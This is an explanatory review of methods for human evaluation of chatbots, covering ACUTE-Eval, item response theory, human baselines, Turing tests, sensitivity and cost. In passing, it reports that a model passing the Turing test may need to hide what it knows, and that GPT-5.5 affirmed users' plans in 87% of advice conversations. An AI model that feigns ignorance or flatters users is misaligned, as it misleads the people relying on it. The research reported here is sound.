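Some conversations reveal more about a model than others. If both conversations contain only greetings, the vote is nearly random. Sedoc and Ungar (2020), in *Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, measure this difference with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability from their exam answers and, at the same time, how well each question separates strong students from weak ones.

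In Sedoc and Ungar's version, the "student" is a pair of chatbots and the "question" is a prompt that both of them answer. Three judges compare the two answers. A vote for chatbot B counts as +1, a vote for A as −1 and a tie as 0, so the total runs from −3 to 3. The probability of a total of at least *c* on prompt *j* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*α<sub>j</sub>*(*θ* − *b<sub>jc</sub>*)))

Here *θ* is how much better B is than A, and *b<sub>jc</sub>* is how hard it is to reach a total of *c* on that prompt. The new element is *α<sub>j</sub>*, the prompt's discrimination. The higher it is, the more a difference in quality changes the votes, and when it is near zero, the votes are about the same whichever chatbot is better.

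They tried this on the 200 questions that Vinyals and Le had used against CleverBot, with 20 comparisons between systems. They used 19 comparisons to find the most informative prompts, then tested those prompts on the remaining one. The best 100 prompts gave the same standard error as all 200, while 100 random prompts did clearly worse. On a set of 1,000 film-dialogue prompts, they could keep only 150 with a negligible loss of accuracy.

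The best prompts for telling two chatbots apart depended on the chatbots. Asking "my name is david . what is my name ?" can expose a weak system, but two good systems will both answer correctly, and a question about the purpose of being intelligent is more likely to separate them. Prompts that worked well for one generation of models may therefore need replacing for the next.

This result applies to a different situation from Lee's proof, which seems to conflict with it. Lee proved that when preferences are spread evenly over the prompts, no way of distributing the votes does substantially better than using prompts in their normal proportions, and found that Chatbot Arena's prompts mostly fit that condition. Sedoc and Ungar started with a handwritten list that contained near-duplicates and many uninformative questions, so they had a lot to gain from dropping some.

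Sedoc and Ungar's method estimates the difference between each pair of systems separately, so the results don't have to fit a single ranking. Some of their results look like a cycle. The chatbot Cakechat beat a model trained on Twitter, and a model trained on film subtitles beat Cakechat by an almost significant margin, but the Twitter and subtitle models came out equal. Sedoc and Ungar suggest that Cakechat and the Twitter model were easier to compare because both were trained on tweets. The apparent cycle could also be due to chance, given how many comparisons they made.

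They say that their approach extends to ACUTE-Eval, but they did not test it there, and it would need some changes. They use the same prompts for every chatbot, whereas each ACUTE-Eval log comes from one model and has its own topic and human partner. And if judges see each pair of logs only once, one vote isn't enough to tell whether the pair was informative. A possible solution is to start every model's conversations from the same set of openings and treat each opening as a prompt. This is already easy with self-chats, because the researcher supplies the opening.

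Choosing only the most informative openings would also change what the win rate means. If greetings and small talk rarely reveal a difference between two models, dropping them produces a clearer winner with fewer votes, but exaggerates the difference a person would notice in an ordinary chat.

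## Comparing models with human speakers

To compare a model with people, researchers replace one of the two sets of model logs with human-human logs. One person in each of these logs becomes the evaluated speaker, shown in blue, and the other is the partner, shown in gray. Either person can be the evaluated speaker in PersonaChat, but in Wizard of Wikipedia it has to be the wizard. The judge answers the same question as in any other matchup and doesn't know which conversation includes a model.

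In a comparison between a model and a person, only the model's partner has been talking to a machine, and people treat machines differently. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), participants worked on tasks with a person and with a chatbot. One described being stricter and more direct with the chatbot, and more careful to make sure the human partner felt heard. Another said they had interrogated the chatbot "more harshly". A human baseline therefore changes the partner's text (gray) as well as the text of the speaker being judged (blue).

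### People against the PersonaChat models

Li and colleagues compared human speakers with all seven PersonaChat models on the long-conversation question, and with four of them on humanness and interestingness. The table shows the share of votes that the human speakers won against those four.

| Opponent | Long conversation | Long conversation, model in self-chat | Humanness | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
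| Polyencoder | 53% | 61% | 54% | 52% |
| Interesting | 52% | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Lost in Conversation | 65% | 60% | 59% | 66% |
| Repetition-controlled | 67% | 74% | 73% | 76% |

People won every matchup, but they only narrowly beat the Polyencoder when it had human partners. With 140 votes, none of those three narrow wins would be significant. The Polyencoder had an unusual advantage because it picks its messages from a stock that people wrote, so its main risk was choosing one that didn't fit the conversation.

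Most models did worse against human speakers in self-chat than when talking with a person. Excluding the Hugging Face model, whose self-chats collapsed, people won an average of 61% of votes against models with human partners and 67% against models talking to themselves. The human speakers in both comparisons came from human-human logs, so having a human partner seems to have raised a model's share of votes by 5 or 6 points.

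### A conflict with earlier ratings

The Wizard of Wikipedia results are harder to explain. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers chat for three to five turns with a model or a person and then rate from 1 to 5 how much they liked the conversation. On topics that were not in the training data, human partners averaged 4.34, while the two retrieval models averaged 3.12 and 3.14. Yet when Li and colleagues compared one of those models with people, the model won 52–48.

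A rough calculation shows how large the conflict is. Suppose that ratings follow a normal distribution, with mean *m<sub>H</sub>* and standard deviation *s<sub>H</sub>* for people and *m<sub>M</sub>* and *s<sub>M</sub>* for a model. A randomly chosen human conversation should then get a higher rating than a randomly chosen model conversation with probability

Φ((*m<sub>H</sub>* − *m<sub>M</sub>*) / √(*s<sub>H</sub>*² + *s<sub>M</sub>*²))

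where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For people and the retrieval model without Wikipedia, this is Φ(1.22 / √(0.98² + 1.34²)), or about 77%.

| Model | Average rating | Human win rate expected from ratings | Human win rate, engagingness | Human win rate, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, without Wikipedia | 2.54 | 86% | 77% | 76% |
| Generative, with Wikipedia | 2.93 | 81% | 73% | 56% |
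| Retrieval, without Wikipedia | 3.12 | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Retrieval, with Wikipedia | 3.14 | 77% | 62% | 47% |

The expected figures are only approximate, since ratings stop at 5 and judges don't vote by comparing ratings. But they are fairly close for the generative models and much too high for the retrieval models.

Chance probably explains part of this. The two retrieval models had almost the same rating, and the one with Wikipedia won only 52–48 when judges compared them directly, so it is odd that people did 14 points better against one than against the other. People's average win rate against the two is 55%, which may be a better estimate than either result. The ratings are uncertain too. Dinan and colleagues collected 546 rated conversations across five kinds of speaker and two sets of topics, or about 55 for each average. Allowing for that, the expected win rate could be anywhere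 from 68% to 84%, still well above 55%.

One possible explanation is that Dinan and colleagues' raters scored a conversation they had just taken part in, while Li and colleagues' judges had taken no part in the conversations they compared. The raters may have given human partners high marks out of politeness, or marked down any partner they suspected of being a bot. The judges were also choosing someone to talk to for a long time, while the raters were scoring how much they had liked a short conversation.

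Reading a conversation may also make a model's faults easier to overlook. In one of Dinan and colleagues' examples, a person tells the retrieval model that uses Wikipedia that having a physical copy of a book makes them feel they own it. The model replies that it prefers "print and newsreels". The person who wrote that message has good reason to feel ignored, but someone skimming the log may notice only that the model writes fluently about books.

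The partners could also matter. If people make more effort with a human wizard, both sides of the conversation improve, and the raters were scoring the whole conversation. Judges who followed their instructions, however, would not have credited the wizard for a better partner.

The results only partly separate these explanations. The votes fell short of the expected win rates by 8 or 9 points for the generative models and by 15 and 29 points for the retrieval models. If the only cause had been that raters favoured humans, or that human wizards had better partners, the shortfalls should have been similar for all four models. The difference fits the idea that readers judge a model more leniently when it sends human-written sentences.

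But retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings and the pairwise choices also conflict for two generative models on PersonaChat. In See and colleagues' ratings, people scored about 0.9 points higher on humanness than both the Repetition-controlled and the Interesting model. Li and colleagues' judges chose people over the Repetition-controlled model in 73% of comparisons, but over the Interesting model in only 59%.

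A better test would change one thing at a time, for example by asking outsiders to rate the same Wizard of Wikipedia logs from 1 to 5. If the human speakers still scored 1.2 points higher, the difference between rating and choosing would be the likely cause. If the gap shrank, who did the rating and whether they had taken part in the conversations would matter more.

On the knowledge question, people did not beat either retrieval model, perhaps because they don't talk like an encyclopedia. Dinan and colleagues used F1 to measure how much each speaker's messages overlapped with the start of the topic's Wikipedia page. On the unfamiliar topics, people scored 10.6 and the retrieval models 13.7 and 16.3. The generative model with Wikipedia scored 26.2 but still lost to people 44–56, so stating facts is not enough to win votes. For example, when one person mentioned wanting a better showerhead,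 the generative model soon told them that the ancient Greeks were the first people to have showers.

### Employees and crowdworkers

Roller and colleagues compared BlenderBot with two groups of people. They took one set of human-human logs from Google's Meena study, in which employees had talked to each other, and another from crowdworkers.

| Matchup | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meena against employees | Long conversation | 28–72 |
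| BlenderBot, no minimum reply length, against employees | Long conversation | 21–79 |
| BlenderBot, best version, against employees | Long conversation | 49–51 |
| BlenderBot, best version, against crowdworkers | Long conversation | 56–44 |
| Employees against crowdworkers | Long conversation | 56–44 |
| Employees against crowdworkers | Humanness | 59–41 |

Neither of the best BlenderBot's results against people was statistically significant, so there could be a moderate difference in either direction. But the results are consistent with each other. BlenderBot won 49% of its comparisons with the employees, close to what the Bradley–Terry model predicts from their other results. The model predicts 50% from their results against the crowdworkers, whom both beat 56–44. It predicts 54% from their results against Meena, which lost 25–75 to BlenderBot and 28–72 to the employees.

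BlenderBot narrowly lost to the employees but led the crowdworkers by 12 points. Roller and colleagues think the employees had richer conversations because they worked at the same company and perhaps knew each other, while the crowdworkers had no social connection to start from. According to *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, all 100 employee conversations in this human baseline came from 21 volunteers, who each took part in nine or ten on average. The volunteers also knew they were talking to another person.

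The crowdworkers were also doing a different task. Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020) collected their conversations to train chatbots, as described in *Can You Put it All Together*. Each worker had a two-sentence persona and continued a conversation from two existing messages, with instructions to show knowledge, empathy or personality where appropriate. At each turn, one worker in each pair also saw three suggested replies, which people had written but retrieval models had chosen. Those workers used a suggestion, sometimes after editing it, in 20.5% of their messages. If a judge was assessing one of these workers, the human speaker had some help from a model.

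BlenderBot had also trained on this collection of conversations, so the crowdworker matchup compared it with the kind of speaker it had learned to imitate. It could still win, partly because its developers had tuned its replies to be more engaging, for instance by setting a minimum length.

The humanness result is the strangest, because both speakers were human, yet the employees won 59% of the votes. With 140 votes, this is around the threshold for significance, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, judges were choosing the person who better matched their idea of how people talk. A model can also do well on this question by matching that idea.

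"Human level" therefore means little unless researchers report who the humans were, how well they knew each other and what they were asked to do. Roller and colleagues favour crowdworkers as a baseline because other teams can recruit similar people and repeat the experiment. But the crowdworkers' conversations were less engaging than the employees', which makes them easier for a model to beat. Roller and colleagues suggest trying other instructions and ways of matching workers to close this gap.

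### Preferred, mistaken for a person, or equally capable

Roller and colleagues did not take the 49–51 result as evidence that BlenderBot was close to human conversation. Besides the faults that short chats rarely exposed, they showed that it could not follow a pun connecting hay, Harvard and horses, even though it claimed to understand and could talk about both Harvard and horses. It also retained nothing from one conversation to the next. Judges had been choosing whom they would prefer to talk to, and a model can do well on that question without being as capable as a person or being mistaken for one.

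The humanness question comes closer to testing whether people would mistake a model for a person, but judges can't question the speakers as they could in a Turing test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports on the version in which an interrogator chats with a person and a model at the same time, on a split screen. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and after five minutes the interrogator decides which one is. Jones and Bergen first released these results in 2025, from 1,023 games with students and Prolific workers, and later added a 15-minute version.

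Some models received a persona prompt, an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others received only some background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention. The table shows how often interrogators chose the model over the real person.

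| System | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be human more often than they did the actual humans. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each speaker with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a real person may match their idea of a human less well than the model does. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

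The choice of humans also affected these results. Students were harder to fool, possibly because they could ask each other about campus life or the latest slang. The instructions may also have given the models an advantage. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

Being mistaken for a person is a poor measure of capability. The same model, GPT-4.5, had an overall win rate of 73% with the persona and 36% without it. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were right more often when they chose a speaker for *not* knowing something than when they chose for most other reasons. A model may therefore have to hide what it knows to pass. Bergen notes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that AI can already answer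 many questions faster and more accurately than people, and says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

A system that passes in text may still fail in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) collected 2,968 judgments on spoken dialogues between nine voice systems and 28 people, and none of the systems passed.

People can also prefer a model when they know it is an AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with GPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without a chat. The researchers truthfully told those who chatted whether their adviser was a person or an AI.

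Participants rated GPT-5.5 as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing. These differences were large, around 0.9 standard deviations or more. Everyone who talked to GPT-5.5 believed it was an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed they had. The ratings still strongly favoured GPT-5.5 when the researchers counted only the people who believed their human adviser was human, so doubt about whether the adviser was human doesn't explain the preference.

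The preference for GPT-5.5 didn't lead to clearly different decisions. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was significant. Participants may have liked GPT-5.5 partly because it affirmed their plans more often, in 87% of conversations compared with 47% for human advisers.

The human advisers were a weak baseline in one respect, because they were ordinary participants who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while GPT-5.5 wrote 525. Maier and colleagues show that people rated GPT-5.5 above a stranger doing a short paid task, but a friend or a professional adviser might have done better. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) has a similar limitation. After a conversation with a person or an AI, participants chose between an AI companion and a human stranger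 for a future talk about something emotionally important to them, so those who chose the AI might still have preferred to talk to a friend.

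## Sensitivity and cost compared with other human tests

A sensitive test can detect a real difference between two models without much data. Li and colleagues presented ACUTE-Eval as more sensitive than Likert ratings. Later studies compared it, or similar methods, with several alternatives, and their results conflict, partly because the studies used different standards.

### The 2019 comparison with ratings

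Li and colleagues took Likert ratings from the papers that had introduced the models and counted the matchups in which each method could find a significant difference at the 5% level. They compared ratings only within a paper because the earlier studies had used different setups. As a result, some matchups had no ratings to compare.

| Task and question | Matchups with known ratings | Significant with Likert ratings | Significant with ACUTE-Eval, human-model logs |
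|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, engagingness | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| PersonaChat, interestingness | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PersonaChat, humanness | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PersonaChat, engagingness | 9 | 5 | 3 |

In the last row, PersonaChat's main question, ratings settled more matchups than ACUTE-Eval votes on human-model logs did. Across all four rows, ACUTE-Eval settled 17 of 25 matchups and ratings settled 15. The number of votes differed from the number of ratings, so sample size could have widened or narrowed this small lead.

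With self-chats, ACUTE-Eval found a significant difference in all nine PersonaChat engagingness matchups, but a significant difference can favor the wrong system. The nine are probably the six pairings among See and colleagues' three models and humans, plus the three among the ConvAI2 systems. If so, they include the Hugging Face model's matchup with the ConvAI2 baseline. The Hugging Face model won that matchup with human partners but lost it heavily in self-chat, so the significant self-chat result is a poor guide to how the two models do with people.

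Li and colleagues compared the labor each test required on a single matchup between two of See and colleagues' models, Interesting and Repetition-controlled. They drew pairs of conversations at random and recorded how often the result was significant after a given number of person-hours. Both versions of ACUTE-Eval reached significance, the self-chat version sooner. The Likert ratings did not, which Li and colleagues attributed to bias and variance in people's scores.

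Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two models' average ratings differed by only 0.01 on humanness and 0.04 on interestingness, yet judges preferred the Interesting model by 64–36 and 71–29. Noise makes a difference in averages harder to detect, but doesn't remove it. Perhaps raters gave the same score to models they could have told apart side by side, as some participants in the Alexa Prize studies did. Or perhaps people who talk to a model care about different things from people who read its logs. If so, the two methods measure different things, and it makes little sense to call one more sensitive.

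### Five methods on four BlenderBot models

Smith and colleagues ran a broader comparison of five methods. Two were versions of ACUTE-Eval, one using human-model logs and the other using self-chats. The third was per-turn choice, in which the reply a person picks becomes part of the conversation. For the other two, a person chatted with one model. The person marked each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting where that applied, and at the end rated the model from 1 to 5 on each quality.

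To make the test difficult, the researchers compared the standard BlenderBot with three similar models. One had no minimum reply length, and another was the small version with 90 million parameters. The third was as large as the standard model but had trained only on Reddit, without the later fine-tuning on conversations written for training chatbots.

To compare the methods on one scale, the researchers converted the single-model scores into win rates by repeatedly sampling a rating for each of two models and counting how often the standard BlenderBot's rating was higher. For the two methods that collect a judgment after every reply, they combined the judgments into one result per conversation. In per-turn choice, the model that won more turns won the conversation.

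| Contrast | Question | Per-turn choice | ACUTE-Eval, human-model logs | ACUTE-Eval, self-chats | Marks on each reply | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Preference | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| | Humanness | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| | Interestingness | 84% | 85% | 73% | 60% | 65% |
| Model size | Preference | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| | Humanness | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
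| | Interestingness | 55% | 59% | 57% | 55% | 64% |
| Fine-tuning | Preference | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| | Humanness | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |
| | Interestingness | 85% | 59% | 64% | 60% | 70% |

ACUTE-Eval was best at telling apart models that differed in reply length, with win rates of 77% to 85% on human-model logs, though per-turn choice was close behind. Smith and colleagues suggest that a difference in length is much easier to see when replies are side by side, especially across two whole conversations, than when people see only one model at a time.

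In the fine-tuning comparison, per-turn choice was far more sensitive than the other methods. The Reddit model's replies often made little sense in context, which someone taking part in the conversation would probably notice at once but a judge who only reads the log might not. Final ratings were also more sensitive than ACUTE-Eval on all three questions in this comparison, which fits this explanation because those raters had taken part in the chats too.

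Final ratings had the highest win rates in the model-size comparison, but this lead is uncertain because each model had only about 68 final ratings. The win rates have a margin of error of around 10 percentage points either way, so the 66% on humanness is compatible with ACUTE-Eval's 61%.

The researchers also tried mixing votes from per-turn choice and self-chat comparisons at a ratio of one to five. In the fine-tuning comparisons, this raised the self-chat win rates by only 2 to 4 points, and they remained far below those from per-turn choice. The researchers concluded that no method was best overall, and that they would need to test many more pairs of models to say reliably when to use each one.

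### When a high win rate is not a better test

Smith and colleagues assumed that the standard BlenderBot was the better model in every contrast, so they treated a higher win rate for it as a sign that the test was more sensitive. This works only if the assumption is right and nothing except quality raises the win rate.

A bias towards length would raise a win rate in the same way as a bias towards one side of the screen. If a fraction *b* of judgments go to whichever model writes more, and the rest favour that model with probability *p*, its win rate is (1 − *b*)*p* + *b*. With *p* at 55%, a *b* of 0.5 gives a win rate of 77.5%, close to ACUTE-Eval's actual result on the reply-length contrast, and a *b* of 0.1 gives 59.5%, close to the result from the final ratings. The same results would appear if people really preferred the longer replies 77% of the time and ratings were too crude to register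 it. We can't tell from the win rates alone whether ACUTE-Eval was better at detecting quality or more affected by length.

The assumption is safest for fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on conversations should converse better than one trained only on Reddit, and people who chose the fine-tuned model often mentioned that it followed the conversation or didn't contradict itself. The assumption is weakest for model size, since BlenderBot's developers had found no significant difference between the large and small versions in self-chat comparisons, so a result of 49% may be correct.

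Smith and colleagues also adjusted some methods to favour the expected winner. People preferred the standard BlenderBot's first turn to the small model's only 26% of the time, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. Dropping the first turn raised its overall share of preferences from 48% to 52%. There are good reasons to ignore greetings, but they chose which turns to count to separate the models as much as possible. They made no similar adjustment to ACUTE-Eval.

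Counting conversations instead of single choices also raises the figures. If a model wins each choice with probability 0.67 and the choices are independent, it wins at least three out of five about 79% of the time. In the reply-length comparison, the standard model won 67% of individual choices on preference and 74% of conversations. When each choice is counted separately, per-turn choice scores 67% to 70% on reply length, well below ACUTE-Eval. It still scores 75% to 84% on fine-tuning, so its lead there doesn't depend on counting by conversation.

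A fairer test would make the model with longer replies worse by swapping some of them for replies from unrelated conversations. The results should then favor the other model if the method detects quality, but would still favor this one if the method mostly rewards length.

Another approach assumes no winner. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (2023), Liu, Lange and colleagues compared ways of judging each reply during a live chat. They asked whether the methods agreed and how many turns each needed. In one version, people had to pick the best reply, while in another they could approve any number, including none.

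Liu and colleagues estimated that detecting a 10-point difference between two models would take 196 turns if people had to choose one reply, and 667 if they could approve both or neither. But forcing a choice may exaggerate differences. One pair of models split 62–38 when people had to choose. When they could approve both replies or neither, people approved 57% of the first model's replies and 51% of the second's, and the turns on which they approved only one reply split about 54–46. The forced-choice result came from 21 conversations, so some of this gap may be due to chance. ACUTE-Eval also forces a choice, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether doing so has the same effects when people judge whole conversations.

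When people judged one model at a time, they approved 94% of the smallest model's replies and 83% to 87% of those from the three larger ones, even though the smallest model had lost to a larger version of itself in direct comparisons. Each model had only 11 to 13 conversations, and the researchers suspect that some people approved every reply without much thought.

Methods that agree can still be inaccurate, because they may share a bias. In the same study, people selected the first reply on the screen 55% of the time and the second 49%. Randomising the order stops this from favouring one model, but it can't correct for a preference for some feature of a model's replies, such as greater length.

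### A study in which comparisons did worst

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, reached a less favourable conclusion about pairwise judgments. They had 46 students hold 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging about 30 turns each. Paid annotators who had not taken part then judged the conversations in four ways:

- by rating each whole conversation from 1 to 5
- by rating every chatbot reply from 1 to 5
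- by choosing between two conversations
- by marking whether each reply showed specific behaviours, such as contradicting itself or ignoring the user

The researchers call the last method ABC-Eval. For the other three, annotators judged eight qualities, including consistency, relevance, engagingness and overall quality.

To measure agreement, Finch and colleagues had a second annotator judge 100 of the conversations. Annotators generally agreed more on the behaviour labels than on ratings or comparisons, which were about equally reliable. For overall quality, however, they agreed more when choosing the better conversation than when rating each one.

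The behaviour labels needed a lot of development to reach that point. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first pilot, annotators had to keep track of up to nine labels at once, and alpha was only 0.18. In the second, the researchers split the work into smaller tasks and alpha rose to 0.49, partly because the annotators had more education than the first group. In a third pilot with undergraduates, alpha was 0.43, or 0.45 among those who had passed a training exercise.

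The researchers then checked how well each measure predicted the students' opinions of the conversations they had just had. This test is useful for ACUTE-Eval too, because its judges read other people's chats. The pairwise measures were the worst predictors, and the behaviour labels were generally the best. Failures of empathy, irrelevant replies and violations of common sense were among the behaviours most closely related to quality.

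Comparisons also detected the fewest differences between the chatbots. With four chatbots there are six pairs, and each quality or behaviour gives one test per pair:

| Method | Significant differences at the 5% level | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between conversations | 6 | 48 |
| Rating whole conversations | 18 | 48 |
| Rating every reply | 26 | 48 |
| Behaviour labels | 53 | 96 |

By chance alone, 48 tests would produce between two and three significant results, so six is a poor result. One reason is that Finch and colleagues used only 32 comparisons per pair of chatbots. With 32 votes and no ties, a chatbot needs 23 wins (72%) for a significant result, and a chatbot with a true win rate of 60% would reach that only about one time in eight. Smith and colleagues had ten times as many votes per pair.

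Still, the whole-conversation ratings did not save time. At the median times in the study, 32 comparisons take about 2.3 hours and the 64 ratings for the same two chatbots take 3 hours. Each student had also talked to both chatbots in a pair, which is unusual in ACUTE-Eval, so differences between students should have added less noise to the comparisons.

However, this test differed from ACUTE-Eval. Annotators could answer "neither" if they saw no difference, and those answers don't help decide which chatbot is better. They also judged each pair on eight qualities instead of answering one question, and they weren't asked which chatbot they would prefer to talk to. The conversations were more than twice as long as those in Smith's study, and someone who has just read 60 messages may find it hard to remember which chatbot was more consistent.

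The study is therefore better evidence against using comparisons to diagnose specific faults than against asking which speaker people prefer. Finch and colleagues similarly suggest that rating whole conversations may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality, but recommend adding behaviour labels to find out what a chatbot does well or badly.

Agreement can also be high for the wrong reason. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) had groups of 40 crowdworkers judge chatbots' replies to 50 conversations. The agreement score for coherence was 0.77 among workers who used a six-point scale, 0.80 among those who ranked the replies from best to worst, and 0.92 among those who scored each reply against a human one with a fixed value of 100.

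In the third group, though, scores for coherence and readability had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.1 on the six-point scale. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that the fixed value of 100 influenced both scores. The workers may have agreed with each other partly because they all started from the same number, and they may not have been judging coherence and readability separately. The study covered single replies, so it doesn't show how well people agree about whole conversations.

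### Getting the same result twice

A good test should also give similar results when another team repeats it. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) designed a rating method with this in mind in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. Each crowdworker chatted with six chatbots on topics of their own choice. Right after each conversation, they rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with each of seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting."

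One of the six chatbots was deliberately bad, sending random replies with some words swapped for words from other conversations. The researchers discarded the data of any worker who didn't rate it significantly below the others. They also subtracted each worker's average score to adjust for harsh and generous raters, then divided by the worker's standard deviation to adjust for raters whose scores were bunched together. Kulikov and colleagues' correction could not make this second adjustment.

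Ji and colleagues ran the whole study twice on ten systems (five models, each with and without a persona). The systems' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969. For 82% of pairs of systems, the two runs gave the same result on whether the difference was significant at the 5% level. This agreement is impressive, given that 31% of workers failed the quality check in the first run and 44% in the second.

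The ranking of the good systems was less stable than the overall correlation of 0.969 suggests, which matters to a developer choosing between two of them. Six of the systems were clearly better than the other four, and any reasonable test would reproduce that gap. Among those six alone, the published scores have a correlation of about 0.82, and the polyencoder with a persona moved from sixth place to fourth.

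Repeatability also doesn't show that a test measures the right thing. If crowdworkers reward long or cheerful replies regardless of content, they will probably do so in both runs, so a test could be repeatable and still biased. Repeatability does show that the results weren't mostly noise, and a test without it can't be trusted.

Comparing results across methods can reveal biases that repeating one method would miss. Li and colleagues and Ji and colleagues both tested a polyencoder and a key-value memory network, the type of model used as the ConvAI2 baseline. In ACUTE-Eval with human partners, the polyencoder won clearly, 61–39. In Ji's ratings of the versions with personas, the two models roughly tied, with the memory network slightly ahead in the first run (0.19 against 0.17) and behind in the second (0.15 against 0.26). The two studies may not have used identical versions of the models,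 and Ji's scores average seven qualities, while ACUTE-Eval measures a preference.

Li and colleagues describe ACUTE-Eval's results as highly consistent over repeated runs, but they give no correlation to compare with Ji's. Smith and colleagues divided their data into blocks of 45 minutes of work and reported how much the win rate varied from block to block.

| Method | Reply length | Model size | Fine-tuning |
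|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn choice, counting choices | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Per-turn choice, counting conversations | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| ACUTE-Eval, self-chats | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Marks on each reply, counting replies | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Final rating | 14 | 15 | 16 |

(The figures are standard deviations in percentage points.)

ACUTE-Eval with self-chats varied least, mainly because each vote is quick. People can cast about 40 votes in a 45-minute block, and with 40 votes chance alone produces a standard deviation of up to 8 points. Per-turn choice yields about 25 usable choices in the same time, which raises that limit to 10 points. Both methods were therefore about as stable as their sample sizes allow. The table also shows that counting whole conversations, which gave per-turn choice its high win rates, made its results much less stable.

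Smith and colleagues found that scores from the single-model methods depended heavily on the day, perhaps because different workers were online, so they tested all four models at the same time. Pairwise votes are less affected by these daily differences. The final ratings in the single-model methods also seemed to depend more on the last few replies than on the first.

### The price in hours

For each matchup and question, Smith and colleagues used an average of 5.7 hours of workers' time with the per-turn method and 6.0 hours with ACUTE-Eval. The single-model methods took 4.4 hours per model, but that covered all three questions and both kinds of score. This works out to about 9 minutes per conversation with per-turn choices, 67 seconds per ACUTE-Eval vote, and 4 minutes per conversation with marks and a final rating.

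The table gives rough estimates, based on these times, of how long each method would need for an 80% chance of a significant result on the preference question. The estimates assume that the measured win rates are the true ones, that all judgments are independent, and that ratings are roughly normally distributed.

| Contrast | Per-turn choice | ACUTE-Eval, self-chats | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
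| Reply length | 2 hours | 20 minutes | 25 hours |
| Model size | 146 hours | 15 hours | 16 hours |
| Fine-tuning | 30 minutes | 1.4 hours | 3.3 hours |

The figures for model size are especially uncertain, because a small change in a win rate near 50% greatly changes the estimated time. If the self-chat win rate were 57% instead of 55%, the estimate would fall by half. But the table shows that a higher win rate doesn't always mean a quicker test. Final ratings gave 60% on model size and self-chats gave 55%, yet they would take about the same time, because self-chat votes are much quicker to collect. However, the 16 hours of ratings would answer all three questions at once.

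ACUTE-Eval takes more time with human-model logs because someone has to hold the conversations. For the reply-length comparison, 25 votes would be enough and would take half an hour to collect. If each log appears only once, those votes would require 50 conversations, or about 3 hours of chatting. Stored logs help most here because they avoid the need for new conversations.

Suppose researchers have tested eight models with 100 conversations each and want to add a ninth. If they collect new ratings for all nine to make the scores comparable, they need 900 conversations, which take about 58 hours. With ACUTE-Eval, they need 100 new conversations and eight new matchups, which take about 27 hours at 140 votes per matchup. If they only want to know whether the new model beats the best old one, they need one matchup instead of eight, and the total falls to 9 hours.

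In a first study with no older models to compare, few human tests cost less than ratings. The rater has just had the conversation and needs only a few more seconds to score it, while an ACUTE-Eval judge has to read two conversations from the beginning.

Finch and colleagues measured the cost of each task for their 400 longer conversations, at $20 an hour:

| Task | Median time | Cost for 400 conversations |
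|---|---|---|
| Holding the conversation | 8.1 minutes | $1,077 |
| Choosing between conversations | 4.4 minutes per pair | $290 |
| Rating whole conversations | 2.8 minutes | $374 |
| Marking behaviours, final set of labels | 15.2 minutes | $2,023 |
| Rating every reply | 19.9 minutes | $2,658 |

Choosing between two conversations was the cheapest way to cover all 400 conversations, because each choice covers two of them. The behaviour labels cost about seven times as much, and it was harder to find people to do the labelling. In a trial, most crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk failed the training and too few students took part, so the researchers had to use more experienced annotators at twice the hourly rate.

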